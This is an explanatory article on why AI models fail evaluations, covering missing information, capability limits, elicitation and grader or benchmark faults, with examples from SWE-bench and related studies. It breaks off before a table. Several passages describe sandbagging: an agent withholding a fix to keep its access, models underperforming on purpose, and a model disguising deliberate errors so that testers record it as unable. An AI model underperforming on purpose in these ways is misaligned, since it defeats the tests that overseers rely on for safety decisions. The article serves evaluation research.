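# Why an AI model failed an evaluation: missing information, missing capability, poor elicitation or misaligned disposition

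## What a failed evaluation does and does not show

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks given under fixed conditions, with a rule for scoring the results. Developers use evaluations to track progress and to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A model that does badly may lack the ability to do the tasks, but often the cause is something else. The model may have lacked information that the task required, the test may have left it too little time or too few tools to show an ability it has, or the model may have had a tendency to hold back. The failed answer can look the same in all four cases, and testers cannot tell them apart from the score alone.

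### One failed run, four histories

Suppose a software company's billing program gives the wrong refund to customers who cancel in the middle of a month. The company assigns the repair to a coding agent, a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. After the agent submits a change, the company runs a test that the agent has not seen, in which an imaginary customer cancels on the 10th. The refund is wrong, and the agent scores zero.

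In one version of events, nobody gave the agent the document with the refund policy, under which the company refunds the unused days, less a fixed fee. The agent assumed that the customer gets the whole month back. A good human programmer with the same files would also have had to guess.

Or suppose that the policy was in the agent's instructions. The code that applies a refund to the customer's bill spans four files, and the agent could not trace the refund through them. It edited the wrong function, and would not have found the right one with twice the time.

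A more able agent might understand the code easily but still fail with a half-finished fix, because the company allowed it only 20 steps (a step is one command and its result) and it used 18 of them for reading.

Finally, the agent may have worked out the right fix and deliberately withheld it, perhaps because a note in one of the files warned that agents that pass the billing tests will lose access to billing work. This is usually called sandbagging. *Limitations*, the closing part of a textbook chapter on AI evaluations, describes an experiment that produced similar behavior. Several leading models from 2024 did badly at arithmetic on purpose after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of the skill.

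What the company should do next depends on why the agent failed. If the policy was missing, someone should give it to the agent or let the agent ask for it. If the agent could not follow the code, the company needs a more able model, further training for this one, or a human programmer. If 20 steps were too few, the test needs a higher limit and the model needs no change. The worst case is that the model withheld its ability, because that casts doubt on every other low score it has received. The company should then find out what triggered the behaviour and change the training that produced it.

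Misdiagnosing a failure can lead to a wasteful fix or a false sense of safety. If a model only lacked a document, training it costs far more than supplying the document, and the model may memorize the refund rule and keep applying it after the company changes it. If an agent cannot follow the code, more documents won't help. Anyone who mistakes withholding for inability will wrongly believe the model is harmless at something it can do. That hardly matters for a billing program, but it matters a great deal when the task is breaking into a computer network and the developer's argument for releasing the model rests on its having failed.

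### How outputs become a score

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine which output follows a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt as an input to the system, such as a question or an instruction. Context is a wider term for everything the model receives during a task, including instructions, documents, the results of commands and earlier turns of a conversation. A model can therefore draw on information from two places, its weights and its context, and in the first billing history the refund policy was in neither. Prompting does not change the weights, but fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, does.

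A scaffold is the software that lets the model use tools. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and enforces limits such as the 20-step maximum. A score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. A trial is one attempt at a task, a transcript is the full record of an attempt, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt.

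A model's output varies from one trial to the next, so its score depends on how testers count successes. An agent that fixes the billing bug in 75% of trials has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Two testers using different counting rules could therefore correctly report very different results for the same agent.

Graders also make mistakes, so a failed run may have nothing wrong with it. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's earlier models, first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. With the test repaired and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored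 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, the 53-point gain combines the effects of better grading and better test conditions.

Coding benchmarks show how common the problem is. SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports from open-source projects, and its grader resembles the billing test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a proposed fix must pass tests for the reported issue and tests that check for damage elsewhere in the program. OpenAI later audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left only about 19% of the problems unsolved. Faulty tests could have caused most of those remaining failures, but the two figures don't show how many.

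OpenAI had advised developers to move to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspect, and five software engineers reviewed each one. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the advice. Some tests require details the prompt never mentioned, some prompts point towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. Not all of these errors lower the score. Leading models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, the broken tasks they pass must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

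### Why a failure proves less than a success

If the agent repairs the refund correctly for customers who cancel on any day of the month, it has the capability to do so, unless it saw the solution during training or found a copy of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' own change histories. Testers can look for such shortcuts, and once they have excluded them, a success shows that the model has the capability.

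A failed evaluation does not by itself show why the agent failed. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. An agent is almost certain to fail a coding task if it lacks a policy it needs, cannot follow the code, has too few steps or decides to withhold the fix. The failure therefore leaves the relative odds of these four explanations about where they were before the run. It counts only against the possibility that the agent had the information, ability and steps it needed and was willing to provide the fix.

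Repeating a failed evaluation helps less than one might expect. An agent that succeeds in 3% of trials will still fail 100 independent trials in a row about one time in twenty, and even that small ability may be enough where one success does harm. The trials are also not independent if the same obstacle is present in all of them. For example, a hundred runs with a limit of 20 steps mostly measure the effect of that limit. As a practical rule, Anthropic's engineers hold that when a leading model fails a task in every one of 100 trials, the most likely cause is a fault in the task.

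Later discoveries have overturned some negative results. GPT-4 seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft until researchers built a scaffold called Voyager around it. *Limitations* also describes Kalamang, a language with so few speakers that it was very unlikely to have been in any major model's training data. Google's Gemini could translate from it once researchers had put a grammar book and a dictionary into its context. Without those books, Gemini would have failed a test of Kalamang, and the failure would have been little evidence about its ability to work from a grammar.

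Published research often ignores the asymmetry. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general, not about the models tested. Many models now have an optional mode for reasoning at length before answering, but only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclose whether it was on. A reader could therefore conclude from an abstract that AI cannot diagnose, when the study tested only a small, cheap model with its reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments and acknowledge that a stronger model might have failed too, but they object that readers cannot tell whether it would have.

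### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. People who know how to conjugate "swim" sometimes say "swimmed", and they sometimes can't follow a sentence with too many nested clauses because it overloads their memory, even though they know the grammar.

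Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines should adopt the distinction between performance and competence. Two of the paper's examples show that a failure can hide an ability or reflect a missing one. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare for longer, as if surprised, when experimenters show them objects that float without support. Poor control of their hands had been hiding what they knew. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, which might be because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since the vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was much better evidence that the ability was missing. It is hard to prove that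 an ability is absent, but a failure becomes stronger evidence each time testers remove another possible cause and the failure remains.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define a language model's competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without reference to knowledge. They observe that researchers readily doubt a model's good performance, because the model may have memorised the answers, but seldom doubt a bad one. In one of their examples, an earlier study had found that people handled long nested sentences better than models did, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

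An obvious objection is that anyone who wants to credit a model with an ability can use this defence repeatedly, blaming each new failure on some side condition. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a side condition must actually lower performance and must be conceptually separate from the ability under test. This rule is sensible, but people can disagree about how to apply it. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which a model continues a pattern of letters. Scores fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Another answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did poorly. Whether counting is part of the ability or a separate obstacle is partly a decision about what to measure. The billing company faces the same decision about its step limit. If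 real jobs will also stop at 20 steps, an agent that needs 40 is not able to do them.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Everything so far concerns capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Evaluated Properties*, from the same textbook as *Limitations*, gives the example of a model that can write malicious code but does so only on request. A test of its coding skill would not show whether it writes such code without being asked.

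Failing a propensity evaluation means something different from failing a capability evaluation. Suppose a company leaves customers' card numbers in a file that its billing agent has no need to open, and watches whether the agent copies them out. If the agent does, it fails, and the failure shows that the behaviour occurred. A pass proves little, because the agent may never have found the file. In both kinds of evaluation, seeing a behaviour is stronger evidence than not seeing it, so the weaker result is a failure in a capability evaluation but a pass in a propensity evaluation. Even when the agent copies the numbers, its motive remains uncertain, since it may have misunderstood what the file was for.

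Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. The standard model of a capability test gives the chance of success as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success. At θ = b the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

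P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of a tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u; A is a scaling factor that brings the peak to 1. Removing the upper limit gives back the capability formula. In one illustration, an agent with a liking for red must pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking would. The agent can compare the numbers in both cases. In experiments on six families of models, tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone.

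Capability and disposition are hard to separate in practice. A truthful answer requires both knowing the truth and being inclined to tell it, as *Evaluated Properties* points out, so a model's truthfulness score can rise because it has learned more facts, even if it has become no more honest. *Stated values, revealed habits*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a quick way to sort tests, which is to ask whether knowing that it is being tested would help the model score better. This knowledge would not help with a physics problem, but it would help in the test with the file of card numbers, since an agent that recognises the bait can leave it alone. Sandbagging is an exception, because the model uses this knowledge to score lower on a capability test.

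Propensity results also become less reliable over time, because a tendency appears under particular conditions and those can change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that these conditions keep changing for agents that meet unfamiliar agents from other organisations, so tests on past data become outdated. The less a company knows about where its agent will work, the more it has to rely on tests of what the agent can do.

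## When the model lacks information it needs

The billing agent never saw the refund policy, but it could still have passed the hidden test by guessing that the company refunds the unused days less a fee. Missing information therefore limits how often anyone working from the same files could succeed, but it doesn't make failure certain. The gap between that limit and 100% is the error that the missing information explains.

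### The best possible score

Let X be the information supplied for a task and Y the right answer. A reader who knows how X and Y are related can work out P(y|X), the probability that a given answer y is right in the light of X. No strategy beats choosing the most probable answer. Averaging that answer's chance of being right over all the tasks in a test gives the best possible accuracy:

A*(X) = E[max over y of P(y|X)].

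If the model's actual accuracy is A, its error rate splits like this:

1 − A = [1 − A*(X)] + [A*(X) − A].

If A is the model's accuracy and A*(X) is the highest accuracy possible from the information X it was given, then no reader of X could avoid an error of 1 − A*(X). The remaining error, A*(X) − A, must have another cause, such as a missing ability, a tight step limit or a decision to withhold the answer.

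Suppose a tester builds many versions of the billing task, with four refund rules equally common among them: the whole month back, the unused days, the unused days less a fee, or nothing. An agent with no hint of the rule can expect to be right at most 25% of the time. If it scores 20%, missing information accounts for 75 of its 80 points of error, and the other 5 have another cause. If the tester adds an old email that eliminates two of the rules, the best expected accuracy rises to 50%, so an agent that still scores 20% has 30 points of error with another cause. If the files include the policy itself, the agent has the information to get every version right, and missing information no longer explains any of the error in a 20% score, which would be close to the best possible without a hint.

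Real tests usually mix such cases. If half the tasks include the policy and half give no hint, A* is the average of 100% and 25%, or 62.5%. A model that scored 60% on this test would look mediocre even though it was only 2.5 percentage points below A*.

Testers rarely know P(y|X), but they can establish a lower bound on A*. If any person or model reliably reaches 86% from X, then A* is at least 86%, and a weaker model's shortfall from 86% is remaining error. Showing that A* is low is harder, because every person and model tried so far might lack the ability to do better. Testers have to argue that X is compatible with more than one answer, for instance because nothing in the files favours one refund rule over another.

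### Whose knowledge counts

P(y|X) also depends on what the reader already knows. Given the same files, a newcomer has to guess the refund policy, but a programmer who has worked at the billing company for ten years knows it by heart and has an A* of 100%.

Models also differ in how much of the missing information they already know. MuSiQue questions require chaining several facts together, normally with documents provided. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that without any documents, GPT-4o-mini still answered 13.1% of a sample exactly right and GPT-5 answered 25.0%. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) finds that models tested as search agents can also already know the facts they were supposed to look up. Ordinary contamination checks miss this knowledge because they look for the test's own text in the training data.

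Test builders can filter out questions that models can answer without the supplied information. *RECON* (2026), a test of how agents reason over long records, gave all 1,604 candidate questions to three models without the records and flagged any that at least two answered correctly. The evaluation set has 1,414 questions. The filter only shows what those three models knew, and a later model may know more.

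So a claim that information was missing must be relative to a reference reader. For the billing task, a sensible reader is a competent programmer who has the files and ordinary professional knowledge but has never worked for the company. If the agent does better than A* for that reader, it had information the reader lacked, and the remaining error is negative.

### Information that is present but unusable

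The formula for A* also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. If the messages use a scheme such as RSA, where the encryption key is public, a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The encrypted text and the plain text therefore contain the same information about the enemy's plans, and A* is the same for both. However, the encrypted text is useless to any real reader who lacks the secret key.

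Their remedy is to measure information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the reader can actually use. A method f reads X and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one, which is 0 bits if it was certain, 1 bit if it gave 50%, and 2 bits if it gave 25%. The lowest average penalty within V is

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)],

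and usable information is the amount by which X lowers it, compared with an empty input ∅:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

With four equally likely refund rules, a reader with no input has a penalty of 2 bits. A readable policy brings the penalty to zero, so it holds 2 bits of usable information. The email that rules out two rules holds 1 bit, and an encrypted policy holds none. Decrypting the policy raises its usable information from 0 to 2 bits without adding to its content. In ordinary information theory, processing cannot add information. Usable information equals ordinary information when V contains every possible method.

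Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned this into a measurement for single test items. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on inputs with their answers and another on the answers with the inputs blanked out. The score of an item is

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where g′ is the copy that sees the input and g the copy that does not. If reading the input raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 50%, the item scores 1 bit. A negative score means that the input led the model away from the labelled answer. On three language datasets, the items that an early language model called BERT got right averaged between 2.45 and 3.03 bits more than those it got wrong. Some of the lowest-scoring items turned out to have wrong labels. One item near the bottom of a grammar test was the sentence "Cynthia chewed.",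 which the dataset marks as ungrammatical.

The method needs a large labelled dataset and access to the model's probabilities, so an outside tester may be unable to apply it to a commercial model. The idea is still useful without the measurement. An agent gets zero bits from either a missing file or one it cannot decipher, so its failures will look alike. If a stronger model or a human programmer can extract the refund rule from the same files, the files contained the information but the agent could not use it.

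### Right answers from insufficient context

A context can be called sufficient if a competent reader could reach the right answer from it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition so that it can be applied without knowing the right answer. Under this definition, a context is sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, meaning an answer of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for determining which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A document giving the wrong birthplace therefore counts as sufficient, and a model that reads it faithfully will be marked wrong.

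Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled the questions in bulk, using instructions and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, which means about eight mistakes. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. A simpler method, checking only whether the known answer appeared in the text, got 81% right.

They then sorted the answers of several models on three question sets by whether the context was sufficient. In MuSiQue, whose documents come with the questions, the rater labeled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient. Models did better when the context was sufficient, but even then they gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer. Better document search would not have removed those errors. Supplying documents also made the models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents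 and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%.

Leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory. Others were lucky guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. Sometimes the context contained part of the answer, and the model could fill in the rest. For example, one question asked which role the star of a certain film played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The documents listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so a model that remembered the sitcom could answer. In a few cases the model correctly guessed what an ambiguous question meant, and in a few others the rater had mislabelled the context as insufficient. Memory of the whole answer does not fully explain the result, because the result held up after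 Joren and colleagues removed the questions that the models could answer without documents.

When the context is insufficient, A* is below 100%, but it can still be 50% or 90%. So insufficient context doesn't necessarily explain a wrong answer. If A* was 90% and the model scored 40%, most of its error had another cause.

### Newer models

The models in that study are old, dating from 2024, and there have been few replications. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) examined the same question but again tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro.

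The closest newer evidence is *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles in a collection of 609 news stories. When a search program selected the ten passages most similar to each question, it found at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but all the needed facts for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from these passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. When the models instead received every article that contained the evidence, along with 20 others, their scores rose to 86%, 82% and 78%.

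Most of the errors disappeared once the information was certain to be there, but 14% to 22% of answers were still wrong. GPT-5's 60% suggests that it also often answers correctly from incomplete evidence. The comparison used only 50 questions, and it changed more than whether the facts were available, because the models given whole articles did not depend on a search through all 609. The gain is therefore an upper estimate of how much missing facts lowered accuracy.

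Errors that remain when the model has all the information it needs require a different test. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) points out that a tester can check directly whether the needed passages were in the input, but needs a matched comparison to find out why the model failed to use them. The reason may be that the passages came after a lot of distracting text or were split up. In *CL-bench* (2026), where the context contains everything a task requires, Gemini 3 Pro handled explicit surface rules but neglected or misapplied other parts of the context.

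Models have also continued to answer without enough information. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) made the correct option unavailable in clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. GPT-5 picked a wrong answer about 81% of the time. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 three-part questions with reference material for only some parts, and it filled 71% of the gaps from its own knowledge. Adding one sentence that told it to answer only from the material reduced that to zero. This was a single-author pilot with 30 cases, and a stricter judge model put the two figures at 85% and 2%, but under both judgments the model could hold back when told to. Some models also decline to answer when they have enough information. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 25.9% of such questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

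### Facts, surroundings and aims

These studies mostly concern missing facts, which a document can supply. A model may also lack information about the current state of its surroundings. One question in Joren and colleagues' study asks whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, and a reader who does not know the date cannot answer it from an astronomy book. Similarly, a coding agent may not know which operating system or version of Python its work will run on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that in the original SWE-bench, the larger set behind SWE-bench Verified, differences of this kind could make tests fail spuriously.

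An agent can often find out the state of its surroundings for itself, so we have to decide whether information it could have found but didn't counts as supplied. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) examined agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia-style articles. A substantial share of their wrong answers came after the agent had searched, seen plausible snippets and answered without reading enough of the articles. The information was missing if we count only what the agent read, but available if we count everything it could have read within the limits of the test, in which case the failure has another cause. The wider definition is more useful for choosing a fix, because adding more articles would not help an agent that does not open them. Making the agent read before it answers corrects some of these failures, at least where they are common.

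Users' aims are harder to supply, because users often leave them out without noticing. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five sets used to compare models. GPT-4o labelled 18% as missing essential information, 19% as subjective and 76% as open to many detailed answers, with some queries in more than one class. For example, the best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for someone with high blood pressure. A judge who does not know who is asking has to rate the answers by some other standard, such as style.

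Malaviya and colleagues wrote out the missing context as follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". They then compared pairs of models, giving this context to nobody, only to the judges, or to both the models and the judges. When they compared GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash, each model won the following share of comparisons, and the rest were ties.

| Who had the context | Human judges: GPT-4o / Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini |
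|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Judges only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Models and judges | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

When both the models and the judges had the context, the ranking reversed. The evidence from human judges is weak, since Gemini's initial lead was 40 wins to 33, which could easily be chance. The model judges rated far more queries and show the reversal clearly. They changed their preference even when the answers stayed the same, while the human judges changed theirs only when the models had written new answers using the context. For the human judges, then, the difference came from the models' lack of information. A second pair of models, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5, also changed places among human judges. In the third pair, human judges preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 in all three conditions, so added context does not always reverse a ranking.

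### Requirements that only the grader knows

Sometimes the missing information exists only in the test that scores the answer, so the agent cannot find it by searching and often has nobody to ask. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was itself meant to solve this problem. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 whose descriptions and tests seemed fair.

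The later audit found that many unfair problems remained. It covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each, and at least six engineers reviewed every problem. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one task, the original repair to a function in a mathematics library had fixed three bugs. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. A further 5.1% had other faults.

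For the get_annotation task, A* is close to zero for an engineer who has only the description and the code, because so many names would work equally well. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so its figures don't measure how common such faults are among problems that models pass.

Some unstated requirements are fair. A competent engineer knows that a fix must leave the rest of the program working, which SWE-bench also checks. The refund rule would be a fair hidden requirement if the policy were in the company's files, but not if only a manager knew it. Fairness depends on what the reference reader could infer, and engineers can disagree about that, which is a good reason to have several of them review each problem.

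A model can pass an unfair test if its training supplied what the task description left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. An equally skilled model that had not learned the project's history would fail such a task. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models at length about each problem, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some of them. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because of the unfair tests and the memorized solutions, and the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

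Using six engineers per problem is expensive, so researchers are trying to automate the search for unfair tests. *SpecGuard* (2026) ranks kinds of evidence that a test conflicts with its task. The weakest is a language model's opinion. A stronger kind is a case where the test disagrees with a program derived from the task description. SpecGuard itself goes further and produces a computer-checked proof of the conflict. But a person or a program still has to translate the description into formal terms, and if the translation misstates what the task's author wanted, the proof doesn't show that the test is unfair.

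## When the model lacks the capability

Suppose the billing agent has the refund policy and the hidden test is fair, but the agent still fails. We would naturally suspect that it can't do the job. Checking this requires a definition of capability that doesn't rest only on whether the agent does the task when asked. A capable agent can fail because it runs out of steps, and an agent that refunds $18 to everybody will pass if the test's only customer is due $18.

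### A conditional definition

Philosophers have long tried to define human abilities with a conditional. In the usual form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. A pianist at dinner has the ability to play a sonata even while she is eating, because she would play it if she tried. Her neighbour at the table lacks that ability because he would fail if he tried.

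The same idea works for a language model, with two additions. Success has to be reliable, and it has to occur under some set of conditions B, meaning a particular prompt, tools, time limit and way of sampling the output. A model then has a capability if there is some B for which

P(success | the model tries, B) ≥ r,

where r is the reliability that the tester demands. A score does not measure this probability directly. If testers set aside lucky successes, the score is a product:

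P(success | B) = P(tries | B) × P(success | tries, B).

An agent that scores 20% may attempt every task and succeed at a fifth of them, or it may attempt only a quarter of the tasks and succeed at 80% of those. In the second case, it is much more capable than its score suggests. Worked examples in a prompt mainly show a model which task to attempt, so they raise the attempt rate. Reasoning step by step raises the success rate on attempted tasks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests lowers the attempt rate and probably leaves the success rate much as it was, which would explain why unusual prompts can still get harmful answers out of such models.

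Because of the words "some B", a failure proves less than a success. Succeeding under one good set of conditions is enough to show that a model has a capability, but saying that it lacks the capability can only mean that competent people searched hard for such conditions and found none.

### What trying means for a model

A language model probably doesn't try in the sense that a person does, but the definition doesn't require that. A model counts as trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at that task. Testers can check this by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes only when the task requires it. If the customer cancels on the 20th instead of the 10th, an agent that is calculating refunds will give a different amount, while the $18 agent won't. If someone merely rewords the instructions, the calculating agent should give the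 same amount as before. An agent that gets the amount wrong because it assumes every month has 31 days still counts as trying.

The definition now depends on a second test, of whether the model tried, which may be as hard to get right as the first. A model's defenders could also blame any failure on the model not trying, an excuse that Millière and Rathkopf wanted to limit. Testers can guard against this by choosing the test of trying before they run the evaluation and reporting how many outputs it excluded. If it excluded most of them, the rest support a claim about only a narrow range of tasks.

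That reply deals with biased testers, but not with a deceptive model. An agent could work out the correct refund and then add a dollar on purpose. Its answers would change with the date and stay the same when the question is reworded, so it would pass both checks. The testers would conclude that it tried, and wrongly record that it lacks the ability. The better explanation is that it calculates the refund and adds a dollar, but someone has to think of that or find signs of it inside the model. Changing the inputs therefore exposes a model that is doing some other task or ignoring the question, but can easily miss one that is sandbagging carefully. This method is also hard to apply to some tasks, such as translation, where almost any change to the wording matters.

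A much older objection concerns people who cannot try. A woman in a coma might well stand up if she tried, but she can't try, so it would be odd to say that she is able to stand. Philosophers raised such cases in the 1960s, and many thought they refuted the conditional definition. A newer account treats an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, but Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that it has some of the same problems.

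Suppose a language model were trained so thoroughly that no prompt ever got it to write a phishing email. Perhaps it would write a good one if it tried, yet the training seems to have removed the ability. One way to repair the "would succeed if it tried" definition of ability is to count only actions that are practically available to the model, measured by the probability of the outputs that would carry them out. The model then has less of the ability as that probability approaches zero. Which definition a safety assessor should use depends on the access people will have to the model. The repaired definition is adequate if they can only prompt it, but the original is safer if they can retrain it, because a little training might be enough to make the model try again.

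### How reliable, and with what help

Someone who throws a six with a fair die was able to throw it, but only in a weak sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this simple ability with intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. A program that printed random characters would eventually write a correct refund function, but we wouldn't say it could program. So r has to be well above what luck would give, and how far above depends on the use. The billing company might insist on 99%, since every mistake loses it money or a customer. For breaking into a network, where a single success does harm, r might be as low as 2%.

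An average score can also hide which tasks an agent does reliably. An agent that scores 80% on a set of refund tasks may have an 80% chance of succeeding at each one, or it may always succeed with monthly plans and always fail with yearly ones, which make up a fifth of the set. In the second case, the agent has a reliable capability that is narrower than the test. Testers can distinguish the two cases by running every task several times and reporting the results for each task.

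It is also unclear where the model ends. In the narrowest sense, the model is the function that its weights compute, and everything else, including the sampling procedure, the developer's standing instructions, the tools and the filters, is part of the conditions. This boundary is a convention, and a sensible rule is to count as part of the tested system whatever stays fixed across all tests and in use. If a perfect filter blocks all malware that a model writes, the product can't supply malware, but the model underneath can, which matters if someone steals the weights. Philosophers make a similar distinction between people's general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve but currently lacks the specific ability.

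Giving two models the same prompt can also make a comparison unfair, because the prompt may suit one and hamper the other, just as a mathematics exam in French would favour a French student over a Danish one. To compare what models can do, evaluators should test each under the conditions in which it does best. Any claim that a model can't do something should state the tools, time and training it had.

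### Facts never learned and facts not recalled

Factual knowledge is a hard case for the definition because two different failures can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose a model without search tools is asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and it fails to say Oasis. Its training may never have stored the fact in its weights, or the fact may be stored but the question failed to elicit it. More training data or a larger model could fix the first failure, and a better prompt or more time to reason could fix the second. Giving the model a document that mentions the gig would fix either one, so a tester who did this and got the right answer still wouldn't know which failure had occurred.

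In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the two. They started with the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, because developers very probably train on Wikipedia. A language model picked out facts that looked hard to guess and unlikely to change, wrote questions about them, and used web search to discard questions with more than one right answer. After a partial check by hand, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions for each.

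One of the facts is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two questions test whether the model has stored this fact, which Calderon and colleagues call encoding. Both supply the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name would appear. The first asks the model to continue the sentence, and the second asks for the bassist's name. Four more questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask who the bassist was, in different words, and two reverse the question by asking which band he formed. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

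Thirteen models answered every question eight times with reasoning switched off and eight times with it on, which produced over four million answers. The grade g(q) of a question is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. The two definitions are then:

- A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage questions, with reasoning off.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without the passage.

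Combining whether a model encodes a fact with whether it knows the fact gives five profiles. In an encoding failure, the model neither encodes nor knows the fact. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with reasoning. In two other profiles, it encodes the fact and knows it, either directly or only with reasoning. In the fifth, it knows with reasoning a fact that it did not appear to encode, perhaps by inference. For five of the models, the share of facts in each profile was as follows.

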